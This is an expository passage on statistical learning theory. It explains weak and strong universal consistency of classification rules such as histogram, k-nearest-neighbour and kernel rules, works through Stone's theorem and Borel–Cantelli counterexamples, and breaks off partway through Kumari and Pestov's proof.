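# Strong universal consistency: almost sure convergence of a learning rule's risk to the Bayes error

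## Learning rules, risk and the Bayes error

In statistical learning theory, which studies prediction from examples, a learning rule is universally consistent if its error probability approaches the lowest attainable value as examples accumulate, whatever distribution the examples come from. In the weak form of this property, the error probability converges in probability, so a result far from the optimum is unlikely at any one large sample size. In the strong form, it converges almost surely, so it tends to the optimum along almost every infinite sequence of examples. Until 1977, nobody knew whether even the weak form was attainable.

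### The data and the Bayes error

An example is a random pair $(X,Y)$, where the input $X$ is a list of $d$ measurements in $\mathbb{R}^d$ and the label $Y$ is 0 or 1. A learner has $n$ examples $(X_1,Y_1),\dots,(X_n,Y_n)$, drawn independently from the distribution of $(X,Y)$ ("i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed), and must guess the label of a new input.

There are no further assumptions on the distribution. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, contrast this with standard statistics, where one usually assumes that the distribution belongs to a known family and estimates its parameters. Independence is still a real restriction. In their example of drug discovery, chemists choose by hand which compounds to test, so the labelled compounds are not an independent sample of compounds in general.

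The input need not settle the label. Write

$$\eta(x)=\mathbf{P}\{Y=1\mid X=x\}$$

for the probability of label 1 at the input $x$. This is the regression function, and together with the distribution $\mu$ of $X$ it determines the distribution of the pair. von Luxburg and Schölkopf imagine guessing a person's sex from their height. If 60% of people 1.70 metres tall are men, every guess at that height is wrong at least 40% of the time, however much data the guesser has.

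If $\eta$ were known, the best classifier would be obvious: output 1 where $\eta(x)>1/2$ and 0 elsewhere. This is the Bayes classifier $g^*$. At each $x$ it errs with probability $\min(\eta(x),1-\eta(x))$, and no other classifier does better at that $x$. Averaging over the inputs gives the Bayes error,

$$L^*=\mathbf{E}\min(\eta(X),1-\eta(X)).$$

*A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition* (Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi, 1996) gives an example in which a student who works $x$ hours a week passes a course with probability $\eta(x)=x/(c+x)$, for some constant $c$. The Bayes classifier predicts a pass for anyone who works more than $c$ hours. If every student works exactly $c$ hours, $L^*=1/2$ and prediction is no better than coin flipping. If the hours are spread evenly between 0 and $4c$, $L^*$ is about 0.306. The regression function and the Bayes classifier are the same in both cases, so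 the difference in $L^*$ comes only from the distribution of $X$. The risk of a consistent rule converges to $L^*$, but that limit may still be high.

### Why the risk is random

A classifier is a single function from inputs to labels. A learning rule is a sequence $g_1,g_2,\dots$, in which $g_n$ turns $n$ examples into a classifier. Consistency is a property of the whole sequence, since it concerns a limit. With $D_n$ for the first $n$ examples, the risk is

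$$L_n=\mathbf{P}\{g_n(X,D_n)\neq Y\mid D_n\}.$$

The probability here is over a fresh pair $(X,Y)$, with the data held fixed. The risk $L_n$ depends on the data through the classifier, so it is a random variable.

For example, suppose that the input carries no information and that $Y=1$ with probability 0.7. The Bayes classifier always outputs 1, and $L^*=0.3$. Let the learning rule ignore the inputs and output the majority label among the examples. With three examples, label 1 has the majority with probability $0.7^3+3\cdot 0.7^2\cdot 0.3=0.784$, and then $L_3=0.3$. Label 0 has the majority with probability 0.216, and then $L_3=0.7$. The mean risk is about 0.386, a value that no data set produces. With 25 examples, the chance of the wrong majority is below 2%, but the risk on those data sets is still 0.7. Devroye and colleagues work with $L_n$ because its mean describes "an average data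 sequence, not your data sequence".

### Three rules

Three learning rules recur throughout the theory. Each takes a majority vote among nearby examples, but they define "nearby" differently.

- **The cubic histogram rule** cuts $\mathbb{R}^d$ into a regular grid of cubes with side $h_n$. At a point $x$ it outputs the majority label among the examples in the same cube as $x$, or 0 if the labels tie.
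- **The $k$-nearest-neighbour rule** outputs the majority label among the $k$ examples whose inputs lie closest to $x$. When two examples are equally far from $x$ (a distance tie), the rule needs a convention. Devroye and colleagues put the example with the lower index first; Pestov (2025), in *Universal consistency of the k-NN rule in metric spaces and Nagata dimension*, describes random tie-breaking as the usual choice.
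- **The kernel rule** gives example $i$ the weight $K((x-X_i)/h_n)$ and outputs the label with the greater total weight. The kernel $K$ is usually a nonnegative function that falls off away from the origin, such as $e^{-\|u\|^2}$, and $h_n$ is its bandwidth. If $K$ is 1 on the unit ball and 0 outside it, the rule is a plain majority vote within distance $h_n$ of $x$.

Each rule has a parameter that must change with $n$ so that the neighbourhoods shrink while holding more and more examples. If they don't shrink, the vote mixes regions where $\eta$ differs, and if they hold too few examples, the vote depends largely on chance. For the histogram and kernel rules, the standard conditions are $h_n\to 0$ and $nh_n^d\to\infty$. A cube of side $h_n$ has volume $h_n^d$, so if the inputs are spread evenly over the unit cube, a cell holds about $nh_n^d$ of the examples. With 10,000 examples in the unit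 square and $h_n=0.1$, there are 100 cells with about 100 examples each. In ten dimensions, the same $n$ and $h_n$ give ten billion cells, nearly all of them empty. The conditions still make sense there, but $n$ has to be vastly larger before they have any effect.

### The plug-in inequality

The majority vote in each of the three rules amounts to an estimate of $\eta$. The histogram rule, for instance, outputs 1 exactly when the share of 1s in the cell exceeds one half, and that share estimates $\eta(x)$. So let $\eta_n$ be any estimate of the regression function that depends on the data, and let $g_n$ output 1 where $\eta_n(x)>1/2$ and 0 elsewhere. This is a plug-in classifier, and its excess risk satisfies

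$$L_n-L^*\le 2\,\mathbf{E}\{|\eta(X)-\eta_n(X)|\mid D_n\}.$$

The rule $g_n$ has excess error only at points $x$ where it disagrees with the Bayes classifier. At such a point it errs with probability $\max(\eta(x),1-\eta(x))$ instead of $\min(\eta(x),1-\eta(x))$, an excess of $2|\eta(x)-1/2|$. Disagreement also means that $\eta(x)$ and $\eta_n(x)$ do not fall on the same side of $1/2$, so $|\eta(x)-1/2| \le |\eta(x)-\eta_n(x)|$. The excess at $x$ is therefore at most $2|\eta(x)-\eta_n(x)|$, and averaging over $X$ completes the proof.

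This inequality is used very often in consistency proofs because it replaces a problem about decisions with one about averages. It holds for each data set separately, so the rule is weakly consistent if the right-hand side tends to zero in probability, and strongly consistent if it tends to zero almost surely.

Devroye and colleagues also give a version with estimates of $\eta$ and $1-\eta$ that need not sum to one. The classifier outputs the label with the larger estimate, and the excess risk is at most the sum of the two mean absolute errors. In a proof about the histogram rule, one can then divide each label's count in a cell by the expected number of examples there, instead of the actual number, which is random and awkward to handle. Dividing both counts by the same quantity leaves the vote unchanged.

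A good estimate of $\eta$ is sufficient for good classification but not necessary. Suppose the inputs with label 1 and those with label 0 occupy two sets some distance apart, and the estimate is 0.51 on the first set and 0.49 on the second. The classifier never errs, yet the right-hand side of the inequality equals 0.98.

### Two laws of large numbers

Coin tossing illustrates the difference between the weak and strong forms. Suppose we toss a coin repeatedly and record the fraction of heads. By the weak law of large numbers, the probability that this fraction differs from the true chance of heads by more than a given amount, say 0.01, tends to zero as the number of tosses grows. This applies to each number of tosses separately. The strong law is about a single infinite sequence of tosses, along which the fraction of heads converges to the true chance with probability one. Convergence to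 the true chance fails on some sequences, such as endless heads, but together these have probability zero.

A learning rule is weakly consistent for a distribution if $L_n\to L^*$ in probability, which is equivalent to $\mathbf{E}L_n\to L^*$ because the risk lies between $L^*$ and 1. It is strongly consistent if $L_n\to L^*$ with probability one. Here the risk is followed along a sample path, an infinite sequence of examples whose first $n$ members are the training data at size $n$.

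The majority rule above, where $Y=1$ with probability 0.7, has both properties. By the weak law of large numbers, the probability of a wrong majority tends to zero. By the strong law, on almost every sample path there is a sample size, depending on the path, beyond which the fraction of 1s stays above one half and $L_n$ is exactly 0.3.

The relation between the two forms of consistency is harder to judge for less trivial rules. Devroye and colleagues write that they are equivalent for "most well-behaved rules", while Pestov writes that strong consistency "appears to be a rare phenomenon".

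### Stone's theorem

Weak or strong consistency is called universal when it holds for every distribution of $(X,Y)$. All consistency results before 1977 required restrictions on the distribution, which a user who has only data may be unable to check. In 1977 Charles J. Stone gave the first proof of universal consistency for any rule, showing that the $k$-nearest-neighbour rule is weakly universally consistent in $\mathbb{R}^d$ whenever $k\to\infty$ and $k/n\to 0$.

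If $k$ stays fixed as the sample grows, the risk may not converge to the Bayes error. Suppose the input has a continuous distribution and is independent of the label, and $Y=1$ with probability 0.7. The rule with $k=1$ then in effect predicts the label of a random example, so its expected risk is $2\cdot 0.7\cdot 0.3=0.42$ at every sample size, while the Bayes error is 0.3.

Stone's argument covers any estimate of the form $\eta_n(x)=\sum_i W_{ni}(x)Y_i$, where the weights $W_{ni}(x)$ are nonnegative, sum to one and depend on the inputs but not on the labels. Three conditions, required for every distribution of $X$, are enough:

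1. There is a constant $c$ such that $\mathbf{E}\sum_i W_{ni}(X)f(X_i)\le c\,\mathbf{E}f(X)$ for every nonnegative function $f$ with a finite mean.
2. The expected total weight on examples farther than $a$ from $X$ tends to zero, for every $a>0$.
3. The expected size of the largest single weight tends to zero.

The proof compares $\eta_n$ with the average $\sum_i W_{ni}(x)\eta(X_i)$, which has the same weights but no label noise. Given the inputs, the deviations $Y_i-\eta(X_i)$ are uncorrelated, so the mean squared difference between the two averages is at most the expected largest weight, which tends to zero by condition 3. The remaining error comes from the difference between $\eta$ at $X$ and $\eta$ at the neighbours of $X$. Condition 2 makes this small if $\eta$ is continuous and vanishes outside a bounded set. An arbitrary $\eta$ need not be continuous anywhere, but such functions can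 approximate it as closely as desired in mean square, and condition 1 ensures that an approximation that is good on average at $X$ is also good on average at the neighbours. The plug-in inequality then converts the result into one about risk.

For nearest neighbours, every weight is $1/k$ or 0, so condition 3 reduces to $k\to\infty$. Condition 2 holds because the $k$-th neighbour approaches $X$ as $k/n\to 0$. Condition 1 follows because a point in $\mathbb{R}^d$ can be among the $k$ nearest neighbours of at most $c_d k$ other points, where the constant $c_d$ depends only on the dimension.

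Consistency results for other rules soon followed. Devroye and Wagner (1980), in *Distribution-Free Consistency Results in Nonparametric Discrimination and Regression Function Estimation*, proved weak universal consistency for kernel rules with a bounded kernel that vanishes outside a bounded set, under the bandwidth conditions above. Spiegelman and Sacks (1980), in *Consistent Window Estimation in Nonparametric Regression*, obtained a similar result for window estimates. For the histogram rule, Devroye and colleagues credit work by Gordon and Olshen from 1978 and 1980. They also show that all three rules are strongly universally consistent.

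"Every distribution" includes some very odd ones, such as this example from Devroye and colleagues. List the rational numbers in $[0,1]$ as $r_1,r_2,r_3,\dots$ and toss a fair coin. On heads, draw $X$ uniformly from $[0,1]$, which gives an irrational number with probability one. On tails, let $X$ be $r_i$ with probability $1/2^i$. The label is 1 if $X$ is rational and 0 if not. The label is a function of the input, so $L^*=0$, but every interval, however short, contains both rational and irrational numbers. No finite-precision measurement could tell them apart, and a nearest-neighbour rule compares inputs only by distance.

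Even so, the rule with $k=1$ is consistent here. In a sample of 20,000 examples, about half are rational. The first ten rationals on the list carry all but a thousandth of the rational probability, and the chance that any of the ten is missing from the data is below one in 10,000. A new input equal to one of them has a neighbour at distance zero with the correct label. A new irrational input is misclassified if its nearest neighbour is rational, but this rarely happens. The 10,000 or so rational examples typically include only about 14 distinct numbers, while the irrational examples are all different and fill the gaps between them. Each distinct rational is the nearest example for roughly 1/10,000 of the interval, so together they cause errors on between one and two thousandths of it.

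Stone's proof covers the same distribution through its approximation step. The regression function is 1 at the rationals and 0 elsewhere, so it is discontinuous at every point. But a continuous function that has narrow spikes of height 1 at the first few $r_i$ and is 0 away from them differs from it very little on average, because the remaining rationals have almost no probability.

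## Almost sure convergence and the other ways a risk can converge

The excess risk $\Delta_n=L_n-L^*$ is a random variable between 0 and 1, and it can tend to zero in four senses:

- **In expectation:** $\mathbf{E}\Delta_n\to 0$.
- **In probability:** $\mathbf{P}\{\Delta_n>\epsilon\}\to 0$ for every $\epsilon>0$.
- **Almost surely:** $\mathbf{P}\{\Delta_n\to 0\}=1$.
- **Completely:** $\sum_{n}\mathbf{P}\{\Delta_n>\epsilon\}<\infty$ for every $\epsilon>0$.

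Complete convergence implies almost sure convergence, which implies convergence in probability. Neither converse holds in general. Convergence in probability and convergence in expectation are both equivalent to weak consistency.

Their equivalence follows from two inequalities, valid for every $\epsilon>0$:

$$\mathbf{P}\{\Delta_n>\epsilon\}\le\frac{\mathbf{E}\Delta_n}{\epsilon},\qquad \mathbf{E}\Delta_n\le\epsilon+\mathbf{P}\{\Delta_n>\epsilon\}.$$

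The first follows from Markov's inequality: if a nonnegative variable exceeds $\epsilon$ with probability $p$, its mean is at least $p\epsilon$. So if the mean excess tends to zero, the probability on the left does too. For the second, data sets with excess at most $\epsilon$ contribute at most $\epsilon$ to the mean, and the others contribute at most their total probability, because the excess never exceeds 1. If that probability tends to zero for every $\epsilon > 0$, the mean is eventually below $2\epsilon$ for every $\epsilon > 0$, so it tends to zero too.

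The second inequality needs the bound on the risk. A variable that equals $n$ with probability $1/n$ and 0 otherwise tends to zero in probability, but its mean is always 1.

### One sample size and all later ones

Almost sure convergence is easier to compare with the weak form after a reformulation. As Devroye and colleagues note in their appendix, $\Delta_n\to 0$ almost surely if and only if, for every $\epsilon>0$,

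$$\mathbf{P}\Big\{\sup_{m\ge n}\Delta_m>\epsilon\Big\}\to 0\quad\text{as } n\to\infty.$$

This is the probability that the excess risk exceeds $\epsilon$ at size $n$ or at any later size. To see the equivalence, let $B_n$ be the event that $\Delta_m>\epsilon$ for some $m\ge n$. These events shrink as $n$ grows, and their intersection is the event that the excess risk exceeds $\epsilon$ at infinitely many sizes. The probabilities of shrinking events converge to the probability of their intersection, so $\mathbf{P}(B_n)\to 0$ exactly when this intersection has probability zero. A sample path fails to converge only if it lies in the intersection for some $\epsilon$ among $1,1/2,1/3,\dots$, and a countable union of events of probability zero has probability zero.

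Since $B_n$ contains the event $\Delta_n>\epsilon$, almost sure convergence implies convergence in probability. It also limits the probability of a large excess risk at any size from $n$ on, rather than at $n$ alone. Suppose the excess risk at $n=10{,}000$ is above 0.01 with probability 5%. If 100 people each collect their own 10,000 examples, about 95 of them have a good classifier, but all 100 may still get a bad one later, as they add examples and retrain. If instead $\mathbf{P}(B_n)$ is 5% at $n=10{,}000$, about 95 of them have a good classifier at that size and at every larger one.

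Under the majority rule from the previous section, with ties going to label 1, the probability of a wrong majority with 25 examples is 0.0175. If the 1s lead by $s$, the 0s ever overtake them with probability $(3/7)^{s+1}$. Averaging this over the possible leads at $n=25$ gives a probability of 0.025 that the majority is wrong at size 25 or any later size, which is $10/7$ of the probability at size 25 alone. Requiring the majority to be right at every size from 25 onward therefore raises the probability of failure by only 0.0075.

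Under almost sure convergence, the last sample size at which the excess risk is at least $\epsilon$ is finite with probability one, but it depends on the sample path and may have no upper bound across paths. Almost sure convergence therefore does not guarantee a fixed sample size after which the excess risk stays below $\epsilon$ on almost every path.

### The Borel–Cantelli lemmas

The probability of an event that involves infinitely many sample sizes is usually hard to compute directly. The two Borel–Cantelli lemmas reduce the problem to a sum of probabilities, each involving a single sample size. Let $A_1,A_2,\dots$ be events, for instance $A_n=\{\Delta_n>\epsilon\}$.

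**First lemma.** If $\sum_n\mathbf{P}(A_n)<\infty$, then with probability one only finitely many of the $A_n$ occur.

**Second lemma.** If the $A_n$ are independent and $\sum_n\mathbf{P}(A_n)=\infty$, then with probability one infinitely many of them occur.

The first lemma holds for any events, independent or not, because the probability that at least one of $A_n,A_{n+1},\dots$ occurs is at most $\sum_{m\ge n}\mathbf{P}(A_m)$, and the tail of a convergent series tends to zero. The same argument proves that complete convergence implies almost sure convergence.

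For the second lemma, independence gives the probability that none of $A_n,\dots,A_N$ occurs as a product. Since $1-p\le e^{-p}$,

$$\prod_{m=n}^{N}\big(1-\mathbf{P}(A_m)\big)\le\exp\Big(-\sum_{m=n}^{N}\mathbf{P}(A_m)\Big),$$

which tends to zero as $N$ grows if the sum diverges. So some event occurs after every $n$, with probability one.

Suppose that a rule's excess risk at size $n$ is either 0 or 0.1, call the second case a failure, and let failures at different sizes be independent. If the failure probability is $1/n^2$, the sum over all $n$ is $\pi^2/6$, about 1.64, and the first lemma applies. The probability of no failure from size $n$ on is even available exactly:

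$$\prod_{m=n}^{\infty}\Big(1-\frac{1}{m^2}\Big)=\prod_{m=n}^{\infty}\frac{(m-1)(m+1)}{m^2}=\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The rule fails at $n=100$ with probability 1/10,000, and it fails at $n=100$ or some later $n$ with probability 1/100. Both probabilities tend to zero as $n$ grows, but the second does so more slowly.

Now let the failure probability be $1/n$. It still tends to zero, so the risk converges in probability, but the harmonic series diverges. The probability of no failure at any of the sizes $n+1,\dots,2n$ is

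$$\frac{n}{n+1}\cdot\frac{n+1}{n+2}\cdots\frac{2n-1}{2n}=\frac12.$$

Each doubling of the sample therefore includes a failure with probability one half, however large the sample already is. At a million examples the failure probability is one in a million, but another failure will occur later with probability one.

Even such a sequence converges along a sparse set of sizes. At the sizes $1,2,4,8,\dots$, the failure probabilities are $1,1/2,1/4,1/8,\dots$, which sum to 2, so almost surely only finitely many of these sizes have failures. Similarly, for any weakly consistent rule there are sizes $n_1<n_2<\dots$ such that $\mathbf{P}\{\Delta_{n_k}>1/k\}\le 2^{-k}$, and the risk converges completely along them. Tomkins (1973), in *On the Equivalence of Modes of Convergence*, uses nearly this argument to extract a completely convergent subsequence from any almost surely convergent one. But the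 sizes depend on how fast the probabilities fall, and therefore on a distribution that the learner doesn't know.

### Why the link between sample sizes matters

The conclusion of the second lemma can fail without independence. Let $U$ be uniform on $[0,1]$, and let failure at size $n$ be the event $U<1/n$. The failure probability at each size is again $1/n$, but a single draw of $U$ determines all the failures, and there are none once $n\geq 1/U$. The excess risk therefore converges almost surely, but it does not converge completely because the sum of the failure probabilities diverges. Tomkins uses nested events of this kind to show that the two modes differ, and proves that they coincide for all sequences of random variables only on probability spaces with, in effect, finitely many outcomes.

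The nested and the independent failures have the same probability at every sample size, so they can't be distinguished by analyzing each size separately. Yet the risk converges almost surely when the failures are nested and with probability zero when they are independent. Weak consistency depends only on the distribution of $L_n$ at each $n$, while strong consistency also depends on the joint distribution of $L_1,L_2,\dots$, which describes how the risks at different sizes are related along one growing sample.

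Complete convergence, like weak consistency, depends only on the distribution of the risk at each sample size. Suppose the learner discarded all its data at each step and drew a fresh sample of size $n$. The risks $L_1,L_2,\dots$ would then be independent, with the same individual distributions as before. If $\sum_n\mathbf{P}\{\Delta_n>\epsilon\}$ diverged for some $\epsilon$, then by the second lemma $\Delta_n$ would exceed $\epsilon$ infinitely often with probability one. If the sum converged for every $\epsilon$, the first lemma would give almost sure convergence. So with fresh samples, almost sure and complete convergence are equivalent. It follows that a risk converges completely exactly when it would converge almost surely under every joint distribution of $L_1,L_2,\dots$ with the same individual distributions.

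In learning, the first $n+1$ examples contain the first $n$, so successive samples overlap almost entirely. For the majority rule, this overlap makes wrong majorities cluster. Summing the probabilities at each size gives an expected total of about 0.15 wrong majorities at sizes 25 and above, whether one sample grows or a fresh one is drawn at each size. With one growing sample, only 2.5% of paths have any wrong majorities at these sizes, and those paths average about six each, whereas with fresh samples about 14% of sequences have at least one.

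The definition of a learning rule allows $g_{n+1}$ to be unrelated to $g_n$, so overlap in the data does not by itself link their risks. One can build rules whose failures are independent despite the shared data. For the histogram, nearest-neighbour and kernel rules, however, the failure probabilities fall fast enough under standard conditions that weak consistency implies complete convergence.

### Complete convergence and the law of large numbers

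P. L. Hsu and Herbert Robbins introduced complete convergence in *Complete Convergence and the Law of Large Numbers* (1947). They proved that averages of independent, identically distributed variables converge completely to the mean if the variance is finite. Erdős gave a simpler proof in *On a Theorem of Hsu and Robbins* (1949) and showed that finite variance is also necessary. The strong law of large numbers requires only a finite mean, so when the mean is finite but the variance is infinite, the averages converge almost surely but not completely.

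An example is a variable $X$ with random sign and $\mathbf{P}\{|X|>x\}=1/x^2$ for $x\ge 1$. A single observation of magnitude greater than about $n\epsilon$ can move the average of $n$ observations more than $\epsilon$ from zero. The probability that a sample of $n$ contains one is roughly $n\cdot 1/(n\epsilon)^2=1/(n\epsilon^2)$, and these probabilities have an infinite sum. As one sample grows, however, the same observation can cause large deviations at many sample sizes. A value of 1,000 shifts the average by more than 0.1 from the time it arrives until the sample reaches 10,000 observations. The sample sizes with large deviations therefore come in long runs, and these runs are rare enough for the strong law to hold.

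Berkes, Karatzas and Schachermayer (2025), in *Hereditary Hsu-Robbins-Erdős Law of Large Numbers*, explain the difference between almost sure and complete convergence using $T_\epsilon$, the number of sample sizes at which the average is off by more than $\epsilon$. The strong law implies that $T_\epsilon$ is finite with probability one, and the Hsu–Robbins theorem implies that its expected value is finite. The same distinction applies to risks, because the sum in the definition of complete convergence is the expected number of sample sizes at which the excess risk is above $\epsilon$. In the nested example, the number of such sample sizes is roughly $1/U$, which is finite with probability one but has an infinite mean.

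Berkes and colleagues also cite Heyde's result that, for averages, $\epsilon^2\,\mathbf{E}T_\epsilon$ tends to the variance as $\epsilon\to 0$. For a fair coin the variance is 1/4, so the fraction of heads differs from 1/2 by more than 0.01 at about 2,500 sample sizes on average.

A theorem by Baum and Katz, which Huang, Zhang and Wu (2018), in *Sufficient and necessary conditions of complete convergence*, restate, shows what happens if the sizes do not all count equally. For independent, identically distributed variables with mean zero and partial sums $S_j$,

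$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac1n\,\mathbf{P}\Big\{\max_{j\le n}|S_j|>\epsilon n\Big\}<\infty\quad\text{for every }\epsilon>0,$$

even if the variance is infinite. The weights $1/n$ between $N$ and $2N$ add up to about 0.69, so each doubling of the sample counts about equally, however many sizes it contains. A long run of bad averages then adds little more to the sum than a short one.

### Pointwise convergence and training error

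All four modes describe convergence of the risk, which is an average over new inputs. The estimate $\eta_n(x)$ can also converge to $\eta(x)$ at a fixed input $x$. If it does so with probability one at almost every $x$, then on almost every sample path the error $|\eta_n(x)-\eta(x)|$ tends to zero at almost every $x$. If the estimates also lie between 0 and 1, the error never exceeds 1, so its average over $x$ tends to zero by Lebesgue's dominated convergence theorem. The plug-in inequality then gives strong consistency.

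The converse is false. Let $X$ be uniform on $[0,1)$ and let the label always be 1. Suppose a rule outputs 1 everywhere except on one interval, where it outputs 0. At the first sample size the interval is all of $[0,1)$. At the next two sizes it is each half in turn, then each third, each quarter and so on. After 100 rounds, at $n=5{,}050$, the risk is 0.01, and the rule has misclassified every point $x$ exactly 100 times. The risk tends to zero, the Bayes error, on every sample path, but the classification at every point keeps switching between 0 and 1.

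Risk can also converge faster than the estimate behind it. Devroye and colleagues prove that if the mean squared error of $\eta_n$ tends to zero, then

$$\frac{\mathbf{E}L_n-L^*}{\sqrt{\mathbf{E}\{(\eta_n(X)-\eta(X))^2\}}}\to 0.$$

Where $\eta(x)$ is well away from $1/2$, an accurate estimate rarely falls on the wrong side of $1/2$, so most of its error has no effect on the classification. Where $\eta(x)$ is exactly $1/2$, both labels are equally good. That leaves the inputs with $\eta(x)$ close but not equal to $1/2$, and their total probability shrinks to zero as the threshold for "close" does.

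Training error, the fraction of the $n$ examples that $g_n$ misclassifies, can also differ from the risk. The nearest-neighbour rule with $k=1$ has zero training error whenever the inputs are all distinct, because each training point is its own nearest neighbour. This holds even in the earlier example where the rule's expected risk stays at 0.42.

The training error of a strongly consistent rule also need not approach the Bayes error. Any such rule can be modified to output the observed label at each of the $n$ training inputs. If $X$ has a continuous distribution, a new input coincides with a training input with probability zero, so $L_n$ is unchanged and still converges to $L^*$. The training error of the modified rule is almost surely zero, whatever the value of $L^*$.

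The training error can also equal the Bayes error at every sample size while the risk stays as high as possible. If the label is always 1 and the input has a continuous distribution, a rule that memorises the training labels and outputs 0 everywhere else has training error $0 = L^*$, but its risk is 1 at every sample size.

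## Rules that converge in probability but not almost surely

A learning rule can fail with small probability at each sample size and still fail infinitely often as one sample grows. A small change to the histogram rule can cause this, as can the way a nearest-neighbour rule breaks distance ties.

### The run-of-ones rule

Let $r_n=\lfloor\log_2 n\rfloor$, which is 20 for every $n$ from $2^{20}$ to $2^{21}-1$. If the last $r_n$ labels in the data are all 1, the run-of-ones rule predicts 1 everywhere. Otherwise it makes the same predictions as the cubic histogram rule, with $h_n\to 0$ and $nh_n^d\to\infty$. The rule has no practical use, but its failure probabilities are easy to compute.

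The rule is weakly consistent for every distribution. Let $p=\mathbf{P}\{Y=1\}$ and suppose first that $p<1$. The last $r_n$ labels are all 1 with probability $p^{r_n}$, so

$$\mathbf{P}\{\Delta_n>\epsilon\}\le\mathbf{P}\{\Delta_n^{\text{hist}}>\epsilon\}+p^{r_n},$$

where $\Delta_n^{\text{hist}}$ is the excess risk of the histogram rule on the same data. Both terms tend to zero. If $p=1$, the rule predicts 1 everywhere at every sample size, which is correct, and the risk is zero.

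To see that the rule is not strongly consistent, let $X$ be uniform on $[0,1]$ and let $Y=1$ exactly when $X<1/2$. The input determines the label, so $L^*=0$, and the labels in the data are independent fair coin tosses. Call a sample size $n$ bad if the last $r_n$ labels are all 1, in which case the risk is $1/2$. There are $2^m$ sizes from $2^m$ to $2^{m+1}-1$, and each is bad with probability $2^{-m}$, so the expected number of bad sizes in this range is 1 for every $m$.

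The failure probabilities therefore sum to infinity, but the second Borel–Cantelli lemma also requires independence, and the strings of labels that the rule checks at neighbouring sizes overlap. The proof therefore uses only sizes whose strings do not overlap. For each $m$, the labels numbered $2^m+1$ to $2^{m+1}-1$ split into about $2^m/m$ consecutive, disjoint strings of length $m$, ignoring any remainder. Each string consists entirely of 1s with probability $2^{-m}$, and if it does, the size at which it ends is bad. These events are independent, and for each $m$ their probabilities add up to about $1/m$. Since the harmonic series diverges, infinitely many of them occur with probability one.

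On almost every sample path, the risk returns to $1/2$ at infinitely many bad sample sizes. Along the remaining sizes it tends to zero, because the histogram rule is strongly consistent.

Cutting the labels into strings keeps the proof short but misses most of the failures. For $m=20$ there are about 52,000 strings, and the probability that at least one is all 1s is only about 5%. But a run can start anywhere. A new run of at least 20 ones starts wherever a 0 comes just before 20 ones, which has probability $2^{-21}$ at each position, so the expected number of such runs in the doubling is about $1/2$. These runs are rare and nearly independent, so their number is approximately Poisson, and the probability of at least one is about $1-e^{-1/2}\approx 0.39$. Each run makes two sizes bad on average, which agrees with the expected total of one bad size.

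Training once on $2^{20}$ examples produces a bad classifier with probability about one in a million. Retraining after every new example until the sample has doubled produces at least one bad classifier with probability 0.39, and the probability is about the same for the next doubling.

For other values of $p$, the expected number of bad sizes between $2^m$ and $2^{m+1}$ is $(2p)^m$. If $p<1/2$, the sum of these numbers over $m$ is finite and the risk converges completely. With $p=0.4$, the expected number of bad sizes from $2^{20}$ onward is 0.058. With $p=0.6$, the expected number between $2^{20}$ and $2^{21}$ alone is about 38. So the rule is strongly consistent for some distributions and not for others.

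Requiring a longer run raises the critical value of $p$, from $1/2$ to about 0.71 for a run of $2\log_2 n$ labels, and to $2^{-1/c}$ for a run of $c\log_2 n$ labels. No constant $c$ removes the problem for every distribution. A run length such as $(\log_2 n)^2$ does, because the sum of $p^{(\log_2 n)^2}$ over $n$ is finite for every $p<1$.

Another way to repair the rule is to check the first $r_n$ labels instead of the last. This doesn't change the distribution of $L_n$ at any single $n$, because the examples are i.i.d. and the histogram rule ignores their order. But if the first 0 is at position $N$, the checked labels include it for every $n\ge 2^N$, and the rule no longer predicts 1 everywhere because of a run. The modified rule is therefore strongly consistent for every distribution. It still does not converge completely for fair labels, since the number of bad sizes is $2^N-1$, which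 has an infinite mean.

### When every distance is tied

Nearest-neighbour rules can show the same contrast. Suppose every input is the same point, and $Y=1$ with probability $p\ne 1/2$. All examples are at distance zero from a new input, so the tie-breaking convention alone determines which $k$ labels vote. Let $k\to\infty$ and $k/n\to 0$ as usual. The best prediction is the more probable label, and the rule's risk exceeds the Bayes error only when the other label wins the vote.

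If ties go to the examples with the lowest indices, the vote uses the first $k$ labels. As with the majority rule earlier, the strong law of large numbers then implies that, with probability one, the vote is correct for all large enough sample sizes.

However, complete convergence can fail. All $k$ labels are the less probable one with probability $q^k$, where $q=\min(p,1-p)$, so the vote is wrong with at least that probability. If $k$ grows like $\ln\ln n$, this bound falls only like a power of $1/\ln n$, and its sum over $n$ is infinite. In *On the strong universal consistency of nearest neighbor regression function estimates*, Devroye, Györfi and colleagues (1994) give a lower bound of the form $e^{-ck}$ for this case to argue against breaking ties by index. Breaking ties that way makes the first example the nearest neighbour of every other example, so a single label has too much influence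 and the estimate is unstable.

The usual way to break ties at random is to assign each example $i$ a number $Z_i$, drawn uniformly from $[0,1]$, that stays fixed as the sample grows. Among tied examples, those with the smallest numbers vote.

On the one-point space, both conventions select $k$ labels regardless of their values. The number of 1s among them has the same binomial distribution under both, so $L_n$ also has the same distribution under both at every $n$. As the sample grows, one convention keeps selecting the first $k$ examples. With stored numbers, example $n$ enters the vote on arrival with probability $k/n$, which adds up to about $0.69k$ new entries each time the sample doubles. After the sample has grown tenfold, only about a tenth of the selected examples come from the old sample. The labels in the vote are therefore gradually and repeatedly replaced, and each largely new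 set is another chance for a wrong majority.

### Kumari and Pestov's proof

Kumari and Pestov (2024) prove that if $k$ grows slowly enough, the nearest-neighbour rule with stored random numbers is not strongly universally consistent in any metric space. Proving the one-point case is enough, because every metric space has a distribution that puts all its probability on a single point.

Let $p=1/e\approx 0.368$. The best prediction is 0, with error 0.368, and a wrong vote raises the risk to 0.632. Fix numbers $\delta_i$ between 0 and 1 with a finite sum, for instance $\delta_i=1/i^2$ for $i\ge 2$. The proof chooses sample sizes $n_i$ that increase to infinity and thresholds $\epsilon_i$ that decrease to zero, so that with probability above $1-\delta_i$ the numbers $Z_1,\dots,Z_{n_i}$ satisfy two conditions:

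1. At least $\lceil\ln i\rceil$ of them are below $\epsilon_i$.
2. None of them is below $\epsilon_{i+1}$.

We can make these choices in turn because, once $\epsilon_i$ is fixed, a large enough $n_i$ ensures the first condition, and then a small enough $\epsilon_{i+1}$ ensures the second. Let $k=\lceil\ln i\rceil$ for $n_i \le n < n_{i+1}$.

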